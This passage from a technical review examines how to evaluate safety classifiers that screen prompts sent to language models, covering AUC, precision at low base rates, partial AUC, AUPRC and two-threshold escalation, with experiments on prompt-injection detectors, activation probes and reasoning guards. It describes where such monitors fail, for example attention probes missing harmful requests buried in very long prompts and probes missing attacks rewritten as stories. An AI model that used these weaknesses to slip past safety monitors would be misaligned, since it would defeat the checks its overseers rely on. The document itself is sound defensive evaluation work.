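| 50% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 49.0% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

A precision of 99% on a test set that is half harmful is therefore a poor guide to precision on a service where harmful prompts are rare. To raise precision to 50% at a base rate of 0.1%, the operator would have to cut the false-block rate to about 0.095% without lowering the detection rate.

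*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) writes the same relation in terms of the flag rate: precision = 1 − [(1 − π)f / flag rate]. In the example the flag rate is 1.094%, and the formula again gives 8.7%. Because 1 − π is almost 1 when harmful prompts are rare, a company could estimate precision from its flag rate and false-block rate without knowing the base rate. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-block rate. If the company measured that rate as 0.9% instead of 1%, it would estimate precision at about 18%, about twice the true figure.

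Critics often object that the AUC ignores the base rate, as Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015) do when discussing its use in radiology. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) defends the AUC by arguing that a good model doesn't always need high precision. That seems right for a classifier that only sends prompts to a second check that takes few resources, but less so for one that blocks users or suspends their accounts.

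The AUC depends on which benign prompts are in the test, though not on the share of prompts that are harmful. If a developer adds 90 easy benign prompts to the fifteen, all scoring below 0.38, three pairs are still wrongly ordered, but now out of 500. The AUC rises from 0.94 to 0.994 even though the classifier hasn't changed. The AUC can also fall when researchers test a classifier on an unfamiliar dataset.

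### Sampling error, and an interval with no width

An AUC from a finite test is only an estimate. Hanley and McNeil gave a formula for its standard error. For an AUC of A, measured on m harmful and n benign prompts:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / mn

Q₁ is the chance that two random harmful prompts both score higher than the same benign one, approximately A/(2 − A). Q₂ is the chance that one harmful prompt scores higher than two random benign ones, approximately 2A²/(1 + A). The formula needs these terms because each prompt appears in many pairs, so one harmful prompt with an unusually low score can cause many pairs to be ranked incorrectly.

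The standard error for the fifteen prompts is 0.08, but it would be only 0.03 if the 50 pairs were independent. Using 0.08, the usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either side) runs from 0.78 to 1.10. An AUC can't exceed 1, so this approximation is poor for a small test with a high AUC. With 500 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, the same AUC would have an interval of about 0.925 to 0.955.

Many researchers use the bootstrap instead. They draw a new sample of the same size from each group, with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. They calculate the AUC, repeat the process perhaps 1,000 times, and report the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

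Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, used this method with ten cases per group. Each case is a test run in which one language model questions another and a third grades the conversation for safety, but the statistics are the same as for prompts. They compared ordinary models with "abliterated" copies, altered to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests. The AUC here is the chance that a run with the ordinary model gets a higher safety score than a run with its altered copy. In five of the twelve comparisons, the AUC was 1.000, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 1.000 to 1.000.

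The interval has no width because every ordinary run outscored every altered one. Each of the 1,000 resamples contains only copies of those runs, so the two groups stay separate and the AUC is always 1. An eleventh test might have produced a low-scoring ordinary run, but resampling can't. In another comparison, where a single ordinary run scored low, the AUC was 0.980 and the interval ran from 0.920 to 1.000. Hanley and McNeil's formula has the same defect as the bootstrap, since it gives a standard error of zero when the AUC is 1.

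We can calculate a more cautious limit by dividing the twenty runs at random into ten pairs, each with one ordinary and one altered run. If the runs are independent and the true AUC is A, the chance that all ten pairs are in the right order is A¹⁰, and the chance that the groups separate completely can't be higher than that. A¹⁰ equals 5% when A is 0.74, so the 95% lower limit on the AUC is 0.74, not 1.000. The same calculation gave the upper limit of 26% for zero false blocks in ten prompts. For example, if the ordinary model scored below every altered run a quarter of the time, the true AUC would be 0.75, and ten runs of each would still separate completely in about 6% of tests. The limit holds for any distribution of scores, and would be higher if we could assume a bell-shaped one.

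None of this undermines Gautam and colleagues' main conclusion, which is only that their tool can tell the two kinds of model apart. The AUC was at least 0.89 in all twelve comparisons. But a reader who took the interval literally would think that ten runs had left no uncertainty.

When scores are coarse, the AUC can depend on how the analyst draws the ROC curve between a few measured points, and a confidence interval may not reveal this. Halligan and colleagues found this problem with radiologists' confidence scores, which clustered at two extremes, so most of the area lay under parts of the curve with no patient data. The same could happen with a guard model that gives nearly every prompt a score of zero or one.

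### Measuring only the part of the curve that matters

An operator with a limit on false blocks can measure a classifier's detection rate at that limit. McNeil and Hanley (1984) discuss this rate as a single index for ROC studies and show how to calculate confidence intervals for it. At a 1% limit, classifier A detects 80.2% of harmful requests and classifier B detects 5%, a difference that AUC does not show.

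But the figure depends on very few prompts. With 1,000 benign test prompts, the ten highest scores determine the 1% threshold. If a developer sets it at the tenth-highest score, the true false-block rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. This hardly matters for classifier A, because its curve is nearly flat there, but B's true detection rate could be anywhere from 2.4% to 8.5%. The figure may also be too optimistic, because a developer who reads the detection rate off the test curve has used the test labels to choose the threshold, which an operator can't do in deployment.

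The partial AUC is a compromise that measures the area over a limited range of false-block rates, such as 0 to 1%. Hand credits the idea to McClish in 1989 and to Dodd and Pepe in 2003. Divided by the width of the range, the partial AUC is the average detection rate within it, which is 80.1% for A and 2.5% for B. McClish also proposed a rescaling in which 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation, which gives 0.90 for A and 0.51 for B. A report needs to state the range and the scaling so that readers can compare its figure with others. The partial AUC still averages over false-block rates that the operator may not use. For example, B's figure is 2.5% instead of 5% because it includes thresholds stricter than the 1% limit requires.

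### Does the AUC imply different costs for different classifiers?

Hand's main objection is that the AUC is "fundamentally incoherent" as a measure for comparing classifiers. His argument starts by giving a false block weight c and a missed harmful prompt weight 1 − c. If the scores are accurate probabilities that a prompt is harmful, blocking every prompt that scores above c minimizes the expected total weight of the errors. An operator who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false block has c = 0.1, and should block everything above 0.1.

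People testing a classifier often don't know how harmful each kind of error will be. They can then work out the lowest achievable harm for each value of c and average the results, giving more weight to the more plausible values. Hand proved that the AUC is a rescaled version of such an average, but one that weights each value of c by how often the classifier gives that score. The AUC therefore mostly reflects situations in which a miss is 99 times as bad as a false block if the scores cluster around 0.01, but only four times as bad if they cluster around 0.2. Yet the relative harm of the two errors depends on the application, not on the classifier. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights.

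Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier, but someone still has to choose them. It gives the fraction by which a classifier reduces the expected loss relative to one that can't separate the groups at all. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, proposed a default that gives the most weight to the value of c equal to the base rate. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the default gives the most weight to the assumption that a miss is about a thousand times as bad as a false block. They had card fraud in mind, where a false alarm may lead only to a phone call and a missed fraud may lose thousands of dollars. A company whose priority is not to block benign users would need other weights, and Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend that researchers choose their own where they can.

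Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the incoherence comes from an assumption in Hand's argument, that the operator always uses the best threshold for the costs. They consider this too optimistic, since the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on new data. In their version, the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen item, and the relative importance of the two errors is drawn separately, with all values equally likely. The expected loss is then:

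(1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4

This relation is the same for every classifier, so a higher AUC always means a lower expected loss. An AUC of 0.90 gives a loss of 0.30. A perfect ranking, with an AUC of 1, still gives a loss of 0.25, because a randomly chosen threshold is often a bad one.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, accept that the AUC is coherent if the threshold is a randomly chosen item's score, but they call this way of choosing it inappropriate. It makes a threshold that flags almost everything as likely as one that flags almost nothing, which fits few real applications. They add that the partial AUC can be coherent or incoherent, depending on how one chooses the range and the threshold within it.

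The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about which assumption about thresholds is realistic. For a blocking threshold, Hand and Anagnostopoulos have the stronger argument in this last exchange, because an operator who intends to flag about 1% of traffic has already ruled out nearly all the thresholds in Flach and colleagues' average. But such an operator also has less need for the H measure, because a fixed limit on false blocks replaces its cost weights.

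### The area under the precision-recall curve

Another common alternative plots precision against the detection rate, or recall. The area under this curve, the AUPRC, is the average precision over all detection rates. Unlike the AUC, it changes with the base rate:

| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AUPRC, 50% of prompts harmful | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| AUPRC, 0.1% of prompts harmful | 0.80 | 0.005 |

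McDermott and colleagues dispute many researchers' belief that AUPRC is a better measure than AUC whenever one class is much rarer than the other. They searched more than 1.5 million papers, partly with a language model, and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

Their own analysis shows that the two measures weight mistakes differently. They define a mistake as a benign prompt ranked immediately above a harmful one, which swapping the two would correct. Each correction raises the AUC by the same amount, but it raises the AUPRC more when the scores are higher. Two of these mistakes occur among the fifteen prompts. The benign prompt at 0.72 is just above the harmful one at 0.64, and the benign prompt at 0.46 is just above the harmful one at 0.38. Swapping either pair raises the AUC from 0.94 to 0.96. The AUPRC, calculated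 as the mean of the precisions at the harmful prompts, rises from 0.903 to 0.943 if the higher pair is swapped, but only to 0.927 if the lower pair is.

Swapping the higher pair matters more for a high threshold, because it raises the detection rate at zero false blocks from 60% to 80%, while swapping the lower pair leaves it at 60%. Swapping the lower pair matters more for a low threshold, because it cuts the share of benign prompts that score above the lowest harmful one from 20% to 10%. This fits McDermott and colleagues' advice to use the AUPRC when false positives are the worse error, and the AUC when misses are worse or when nobody knows how harmful each error is. The rarity of harmful prompts isn't by itself a reason to prefer either metric.

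They make an exception where fairness between groups matters, because the AUPRC favours improvements for the group with the higher base rate. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, choosing changes by AUPRC mainly improved the ranking within the 5% group, and in the more realistic version it worsened the ranking within the 1% group. The effect was milder on four real datasets, with mixed results where the base rates were close. If the groups were prompts in two languages, a developer who selected classifiers by AUPRC might improve detection in the language with more attacks at the expense of users of the other.

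## Experiments comparing AUC with detection at a low false-block rate

The two idealised classifiers with an AUC of 0.90 detected 80% and 5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-block rate. In the experiments below, real classifiers with an AUC of about 0.9 also varied widely, detecting between 8% and 56% of their targets at the same false-block rate.

Researchers usually read the detection rate at a 1% false-block rate off the test set's own ROC curve. They are therefore choosing the threshold that blocks 1% of the benign test prompts, and only the detection rate is a finding. An operator can use the result to choose between classifiers at that false-block rate on those prompts, but it doesn't show whether the same threshold would block 1% of other benign prompts.

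### Weak detection behind a high AUC

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a language model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice. These conversations aren't necessarily harmful, but the same statistics apply. The researchers trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations, using about 8,000 synthetic examples. They tested them on six existing datasets of 86 to 2,984 conversations each, 6,461 in total. Half of the conversations in each dataset were high-stakes. The researchers used GPT-4o to label the conversations and discarded those it labelled ambiguous, which probably made the test easier than real traffic would be.

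The main probe had a mean AUC of 0.916 across the six datasets, compared with 0.929 for Llama-3.3-70B prompted to do the classification. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model baseline detected 55%. The paper doesn't name the baseline that reached 55%, so the two comparisons may involve different models.

For one pair, the order reversed. A smaller prompted model, Llama-3.1-8B, had a mean AUC of 0.877, lower than the probe's, but detected more than the probe at 1% false positives. (A separate table in the paper gives the two prompted models higher AUCs, 0.970 and 0.916, without explaining the difference. On those figures the smaller model ties with the probe.)

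The smallest of the six datasets has only 43 low-stakes conversations. One false positive there is a rate of 2.3%, so a 1% limit allows none, and the threshold depends on the highest-scoring low-stakes conversation. A single word can give such a conversation a high score. In one of the researchers' hand-written examples, the probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but as low-stakes when they deleted "emergency".

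McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes and most of the baselines could not work alone where false positives directly affect users, but could select cases for a second check.

Detection was far weaker in *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), which tested four detectors of prompt injection on 47,611 examples. One was Jev, a commercial model trained to give probabilities for automated decisions. Two were versions of Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small specialised classifier, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. The fourth was GPT-5.5, prompted to state the probability of an attack. The researchers chose the prompts and fitted the calibration on separate examples, then fixed everything before the test.

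| Classifier | AUC | Detection at 1% false positives | Attacks missed at a threshold of 0.5 | Benign prompts flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.897 | 8.4% | 17.1% | 13.0% |
| Jev | 0.871 | 12.5% | 64.9% | 4.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.757 | 1.2% | 93.2% | 10.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.714 | 0.9% | 90.8% | 14.3% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest AUC, but Jev detects about 50% more attacks than GPT-5.5 at a 1% false positive rate. Jev is the better choice for an operator with that limit and this mix of prompts, although it would still miss seven in eight attacks. The miss rates at a threshold of 0.5 aren't comparable, because that threshold gives each classifier a different false positive rate. GPT-5.5 misses the fewest attacks at 0.5 partly because it flags far more benign prompts than Jev.

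Random scores would detect 1% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, so neither version of Prompt Guard did meaningfully better than chance. At a threshold of 0.5, both did worse than chance. The larger version flagged 6.8% of attacks and 10.0% of benign prompts. Its AUC is still 0.757 because, at scores below 0.5, it ranks most attacks above most benign prompts. The attacks it missed had an average score of 0.011, so the threshold would have to be far below 0.5 to catch most of them.

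### A test set made up mostly of attacks

Attacks make up 88.2% of Lan and colleagues' test set. Even random scores would get a high area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), about 0.88, because about 88.2% of the prompts they flagged would be attacks. The four classifiers' AUPRCs range from 0.908 for the smaller Prompt Guard, which is barely better than chance, to 0.977 for GPT-5.5.

Precision is inflated in the same way. At a 1% false-positive rate, about 99% of the prompts Jev flags are attacks, but that share would be only 1.2% if one prompt in a thousand were an attack.

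The AUC depends on where the prompts come from, though not on the share of attacks. About 86% of the attacks come from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in external content, and 97% of the benign prompts come from another benchmark, PIDS-Bench. So 84% of the pairs used to compute each AUC compare a BIPIA attack with a benign PIDS-Bench prompt. Differences in prompt length or format between the two benchmarks could raise or lower the AUC, whatever the classifier has learned about attacks. Lan and colleagues therefore present the pooled results as a summary of this mixture, not as a general ranking of the models.

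They also tested whether a second check could make up for weak detection. Jev or Prompt Guard classified the prompts for which its confidence was highest, and GPT-5.5 made the final decision on the rest. The researchers increased the share sent to GPT-5.5 until the whole system missed no more than 1% of attacks. To reach that level, they had to send it between 91.9% and 92.6% of all prompts, depending on the first classifier, and the system still blocked 41% to 46% of benign prompts.

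GPT-5.5's threshold explains much of this result. The researchers set it at 0.053, where GPT-5.5 missed no attacks among its 1,000 calibration examples but flagged 98.6% of the benign ones. A second check that flags nearly everything catches nearly every attack but clears few benign prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't show what escalation could achieve with a less extreme threshold.

How often the second check runs also depends on the share of prompts that are attacks. With the larger Prompt Guard as the first classifier, the totals imply that at least nine in ten attacks went to GPT-5.5, but anywhere from 31% to 100% of benign prompts could have gone there too. Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so the benign share would determine how often the second check runs, and the 92% can't be used to estimate its cost. The 92% was also obtained using the test labels, which an operator wouldn't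 have when choosing thresholds.

### Letting the model reason first

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared having a language model classify text immediately with having it write out its reasoning first. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, and tested it on nine public datasets of labelled prompts or responses. In both modes, the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Unsafe" as its verdict. The averages below give larger datasets more weight.

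| Measure | Reasoning first | Answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Detection at 0.1% false positives | 3.7% | 19.8% |
| Detection at 1% false positives | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Detection at 5% false positives | 46.0% | 62.6% |

Reasoning raised accuracy, the share of correct decisions, but cut detection at a 1% false-positive rate by almost two-thirds. At the 0.5 threshold used to measure accuracy, the reasoning mode wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe texts. The gain in accuracy is therefore of little use to an operator who wants to block very few benign prompts.

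To see why detection fell, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning after each token and asked for a verdict. In one example, the model gave a safe text a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start and 99% by the end. The average score of wrongly flagged texts rose in the same way. After reasoning, some safe texts score as high as the clearest unsafe ones, so a threshold strict enough to let them through also lets through most of the unsafe texts. If only unsafe texts received extreme scores, the operator could avoid this by moving the threshold to 0.999. The reasoning guard described earlier had a similar problem.

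The researchers made the same comparison with eight models not fine-tuned for the task. They also ran ten comparisons on hallucination detection, where the classifier judges whether a source text supports an answer. On average across datasets, answering directly gave better detection at a 1% false-positive rate in all 19 comparisons. It had higher accuracy in only three of them and a higher AUC in ten.

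The AUC was a much better guide to detection at a low false-positive rate for safety than for hallucinations. In safety, it was higher for direct answers than for reasoning in seven of the nine comparisons, and in the other two the AUCs differed by at most 0.003. In one of those two, Qwen2.5-32B had an AUC of 0.882 with reasoning and 0.879 without, but at 1% false positives it detected 24% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 36% without. In hallucination detection, the AUC was higher with reasoning in seven of the ten comparisons. QwQ-32B, a model built to reason, had an AUC of 0.921 with reasoning and 0.889 without, but its detection rate was 39% with reasoning and 52% without. Lynx-70B, a specialised hallucination detector, had the highest average detection rate, 56%, when answering directly, with an AUC of 0.890.

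These are averages, and on some datasets reasoning improved detection. On questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B detected 71% of unsupported answers with reasoning and only 27% without, so Chegini and colleagues overstate their result by calling it consistent across all models and datasets. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised detection on that dataset to 79%, though this requires running the model in both modes. Some of the test sets are also small. The safety results on XSTest move in steps of 1.3 percentage points, which implies that it has only about 78 unsafe texts.

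The researchers also told the models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least a given percentage certain, from 60% to 99%. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, a 90% requirement raised QwQ-32B's detection with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% at 1% false positives, and that of K2-Think, another reasoning model, from 35.9% to 55.0%. The instruction made less difference to direct answers, which still detected more overall. However, K2-Think's 55.0% is higher than the 49.4% it achieved in the main experiment with direct answers and no such instruction, so the gap between reasoning and direct answers can close on some data. An operator would have to choose the percentage using separate prompts, since choosing the best of several on the test set would exaggerate the benefit.

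Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked less well than using the probability of the word. When QwQ-32B answered directly, the two kinds of score ranked texts similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.86, but at 1% false positives, detection was 10.0% with the stated numbers and 30.6% with the word probabilities. On five of the nine datasets, detection with the stated numbers was zero at that rate. The most likely reason is that the stated numbers are coarse, like the scores Claude and GPT-4o gave to emails, so many safe and unsafe texts get the same high scores.

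### Thresholds fixed on validation data

An operator has to choose a threshold before seeing the traffic it will apply to. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) imitated this by choosing each classifier's threshold on 149 validation prompts, 41 of them benign, and then freezing it. Akinrele and Gowda chose the threshold with the highest macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and benign prompts. They repeated the training and threshold selection on three random splits of the data.

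The researchers used the frozen threshold to compute accuracy and macro-F1 on the test sets. They took the detection rates at 1%, 5% and 10% false positives from each test set's ROC curve instead.

They trained on 694 prompts and used four test sets. The first has 149 prompts from the same sources as the training data. The second has 768 prompts, half harmful requests and half ordinary instructions. The third has 678, half prompt injections and half hard negatives. The fourth is a standard injection benchmark of 3,986 prompts, half of them benign.

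The table shows the four classifiers that don't combine several methods. TF-IDF scores a prompt by its words and word pairs, giving more weight to rare ones. BGE converts a prompt into numbers that represent its meaning, and a simple classifier then uses those numbers. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are small language models fine-tuned for the task. Each cell gives the AUC and then the detection rate at 1% false positives, averaged over the three splits.

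| Classifier | Same sources as training | Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | Injections and hard negatives | Standard injection benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.896, 28% | 0.673, 11% | 0.923, 23% | 0.743, 3.8% |
| BGE | 0.933, 51% | 0.828, 19% | 0.647, 1.4% | 0.803, 6.3% |
| RoBERTa | 0.982, 55% | 0.868, 44% | 0.834, 11% | 0.840, 10.0% |
| DeBERTa | 0.986, 74% | 0.854, 34% | 0.878, 35% | 0.815, 9.8% |

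AUC and detection at 1% false positives give different rankings only on the hard negatives, where TF-IDF has the higher AUC but DeBERTa detects more attacks. The evidence for this reversal is weak because the detection rates differ by only 12 percentage points, while their standard deviations across the three splits were 9 points for TF-IDF and 19 for DeBERTa. With 339 benign prompts, a 1% limit also allows only three false positives, so the true false positive rate at such a threshold could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.6%.

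A clearer reversal appears among the classifiers that combine methods. One of them uses BGE's score when BGE is confident and passes uncertain prompts to other models. On the harmful requests and ordinary instructions, it had an AUC of 0.784 but detected nothing at 1% false positives in any of the three splits. TF-IDF had a lower AUC, 0.673, but detected 11%. The combined classifier may have failed because scores from different models are on different scales, so some benign prompts get the highest scores.

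Akinrele and Gowda suspect that poor calibration explains much of the weak detection at low false positive rates, and they suggest temperature scaling as a possible remedy. Temperature scaling can't improve the detection rates in the table, because it keeps the scores in the same order. Raising detection at a fixed false positive rate requires changing that order, for example through better training data or a different model.

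### AUC as a first comparison

Akinrele and Gowda stress the gap between ranking and usefulness in deployment, but their results for these four classifiers also support using the AUC. In three of the four test sets, the AUC ranks the classifiers in the same order as detection at 1% false positives. In the fourth, only the top two are swapped. Macro-F1 at the frozen threshold gives a different order in all four. On the standard injection benchmark, BGE and TF-IDF have the best macro-F1 but detect the least at 1% false positives. A badly placed threshold can give a good classifier a poor macro-F1, but it doesn't affect the AUC.

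The AUC also varies less than detection at a low false-block rate, because it uses every prompt instead of depending on a few high-scoring benign ones. On the test set from the same sources as the training data, the standard deviation across the three splits was 0.007 for RoBERTa's AUC and 10 percentage points for its detection at 1% false positives. That test set has only 40 benign prompts, so a single unusual one can set the threshold.

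A developer who hasn't yet chosen a threshold, or decided whether the classifier will block prompts or send them to a second check, can therefore reasonably use AUC to discard weak candidates. AUC would have correctly ruled out both versions of Prompt Guard in favour of Jev or GPT-5.5. But it is a poor basis for choosing between classifiers with similar AUCs, as the comparison of Jev and GPT-5.5 shows. For that choice, the developer needs detection rates at the intended false-block rate, and enough benign prompts to measure them.

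Even then, the result applies only to similar prompts. RoBERTa's detection at 1% false positives ranged from 10% to 55% across the four test sets. These figures are also favourable to RoBERTa, because a separate threshold was chosen for each test set to give 1% false positives on it. A deployed classifier would have to use one threshold for all four kinds of prompt, so its false-block rate could differ between them.

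## Experiments that set a low and a high threshold

The experiments above show that a threshold high enough to let nearly all benign prompts through usually misses many attacks. If a second check handles the prompts in the escalation band between the two thresholds, the high threshold only has to catch obvious attacks, and the low one only has to let through prompts that are almost certainly harmless.

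### Choosing the pair

An operator can choose the two thresholds from a calibration set in six steps:

1. Set a tolerated miss rate for the low threshold, such as 2%. Place the threshold as high as possible while at most 2% of harmful calibration prompts score below it.
2. Set a tolerated false-block rate for the high threshold, such as 0.1%. Place the threshold as low as possible while at most 0.1% of benign calibration prompts reach it. (The conformal rule places it slightly more strictly.)
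3. Set a budget for escalation, which is the largest share of traffic that the second check can handle. Estimate the share between the thresholds, counting benign and harmful prompts in the proportions expected in real traffic.
4. Run the second check on the calibration prompts in the escalation band and count its errors.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other pairs that respect the two error limits, and keep the pair within budget that makes the fewest or least serious errors.
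6. Measure the chosen pair on a separate test set.

If step 1 puts the low threshold above the high one, the classifier doesn't need a second check, because any single threshold between the two meets both limits. If no pair fits the budget, the operator has to accept more errors, run more checks or find a better classifier.

The errors of the whole system come from both stages:

false-block rate = share of benign prompts blocked outright + (share of benign prompts escalated × share of those that the second check blocks)

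miss rate = share of harmful prompts allowed outright + (share of harmful prompts escalated × share of those that the second check allows)

A sweep over the fifteen prompts from the earlier example looks like this:

| Low threshold | High threshold | Prompts escalated | Benign prompts blocked outright | Harmful prompts allowed outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.75 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
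| 0.35 | 0.60 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the second check makes no mistakes, raising the low threshold can only add misses, and lowering the high threshold can only add false blocks. The operator can therefore consider the two changes separately. Here each change saves two checks but adds one error, so the choice depends on whether a miss or a false block is worse.

### The weights in the Gemini probe study

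Kramár and colleagues did not set a separate limit for each kind of error. They looked for the thresholds with the lowest weighted average of several error rates:

weighted error = sum of (weight × error rate) / sum of weights

False blocks of ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5 and false blocks of hard negatives 2. A threshold change that adds one percentage point of false blocks on ordinary traffic is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces missed attacks by more than ten points. In the fifteen-prompt example, raising the low threshold to 0.50 misses one attack in five, which adds 5 × 20 = 100 to the weighted sum. Lowering the high threshold to 0.60 blocks one benign prompt in ten, which adds 50 × 10 = 500 if the benign prompts count as ordinary traffic. With these weights, raising the low threshold is the better choice for an operator who can run only two checks.

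The weights apply to rates, not to numbers of prompts, so they don't mean that one false block is worse than one missed attack. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is an attack. In a million prompts, one percentage point of false blocks is 9,990 benign prompts blocked, and ten points of missed attacks is 100 attacks missed. The weights count these as equally bad, so they treat one missed attack as about as bad as 100 false blocks.

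The researchers chose each probe's single blocking threshold on a narrow validation set of short ordinary prompts and short attacks, to avoid fitting the thresholds to the kinds of prompts used in the test. The test also included hard negatives, conversations of several turns, very long prompts, known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) and attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. The weight for hard negatives therefore affected the test scores but not the choice of thresholds.

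The published test errors of all sixteen classifiers match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not the 5 stated in the formula. With the stated weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash would have an error of about 3.1% instead of the published 2.04%, and the researchers' main probe would have one of about 4.2% instead of 2.64%.

An earlier version of the study gave missed attacks a weight of 1, lower than in the final version. With the main type of probe, 0.21% of short ordinary prompts were falsely blocked, compared with 0.7% in the final version. But the probe missed 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%, and 69.6% of attacks rewritten as stories instead of 42.5%. The researchers raised the weight because they considered these miss rates extremely high.

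### One threshold on short and long prompts

The long test prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, most of them code that the researchers added before or after a request. The researchers trained the probes below without long prompts and set their thresholds using only short ones. Each classifier in the table makes a single decision, with no escalation.

| Classifier | Short ordinary prompts blocked | Long ordinary prompts blocked | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
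|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.88% |
| Main probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The first two probes perform similarly on short prompts and fail in opposite ways on long ones. Each of the MultiMax probe's twenty scoring heads scores every token and keeps only its highest score, and the probe adds up the twenty results. Each head has far more chances of a high score in a prompt of 900,000 tokens than in a short one, which probably explains why this probe blocked 667 of the 812 long ordinary prompts.

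The attention probe instead takes a weighted average over all the tokens, so a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code may barely raise the score. The probe blocked none of the 812 long ordinary prompts. If those prompts were independent, the 95% upper limit on its false-block rate would be 0.37%, so the low rate is fairly well established. But the rate is low mostly because hardly any long prompt scores high, whether harmful or not.

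The main probe combines the two ideas by calculating a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and keeping the highest. This works much better on long prompts.

A second check may not correct failures like these. If long attacks score below the low threshold, they never reach the second check, and if long benign prompts score above the high threshold, the system blocks them without running it. An operator who expects long prompts therefore needs to include them in the calibration set, and may need separate thresholds for them.

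### Deferring uncertain prompts to Gemini

When Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, Gemini decides the prompts in the escalation band. They describe two ways of choosing the band.

The simpler way is a symmetric band around the probe's single blocking threshold, so the operator varies only the distance from the centre to each edge. At a distance of zero, every decision comes from the probe, and at a large enough distance, every decision comes from Gemini. The drawback is that the band widens on both sides even when only one side needs to be wider. In the fifteen-prompt example, a band centred on 0.75 has to reach down to 0.38 to include the lowest-scoring attack. It then also covers every score above 0.75, so the second check handles seven prompts instead of four. The extra three are attacks that the first classifier had already identified correctly.

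The other way lets the two thresholds move independently. Gemini starts by checking every prompt. The procedure then shifts prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range, with the probe allowing the lowest-scoring prompts and blocking the highest-scoring ones. Each step extends whichever end adds the least weighted error per Gemini call saved. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is right about some prompts that Gemini gets wrong. The two ends don't affect each other, so the procedure can find the best trade-off between cost and error without trying every pair of thresholds.

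If the budget falls between two pairs of thresholds, the system can switch between them at random. Kramár and colleagues point out that this could help attackers, who can resend a prompt until they get a favourable decision. The pair with the lowest overall error can be used without randomness.

On the test prompts, the best pair had a lower weighted error than either the main probe (2.64%) or Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) alone, and it deferred about 8% of prompts to Flash. Deferring more raised the error again. The researchers also report that the probe and Flash together can achieve a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its inference cost. Flash was a better second check than the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost.

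Combining two classifiers can work better than using either alone when they fail on different prompts. The main probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks and blocked 6.7% of short hard negatives, while Flash missed 8.7% and blocked 14.1%. But Flash was better at recognising attacks rewritten as stories, missing 20.7% of them compared with 42.5% for the probe.

The evidence that the combination is better than Flash alone is weak, however. The error bars are wide, and most of the 95% intervals overlap. The method behind them is also rough. The interval for the probe reflects only how much the result would change if the researchers trained it again from other random starting points, while the interval for Flash reflects only the limited number of test prompts. To combine the two, they used this approximation:

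combined error ≈ (1 − share deferred) × probe error + share deferred × Flash error

The formula would be right if the deferred prompts were a random sample, but they are the ones the probe is unsure about. Its result is always between the two separate errors, so it can't represent the improvement the experiment found.

It is also unclear how the researchers chose the two thresholds. They write in one passage that they set them on validation prompts, and in another that they varied them and plotted the test results directly. They consider the second method harmless because it varies only one parameter, although there are two thresholds. Choosing the lowest point on a curve of test results makes the error look lower than it would be on new prompts.

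The deferred share is also uncertain. The main text gives 8%, but an appendix gives about 3% for the same pair. The cost in ordinary use would depend mostly on the share of benign prompts deferred, which neither figure gives because more than a third of the test prompts are attacks, most of them versions of known jailbreaks.
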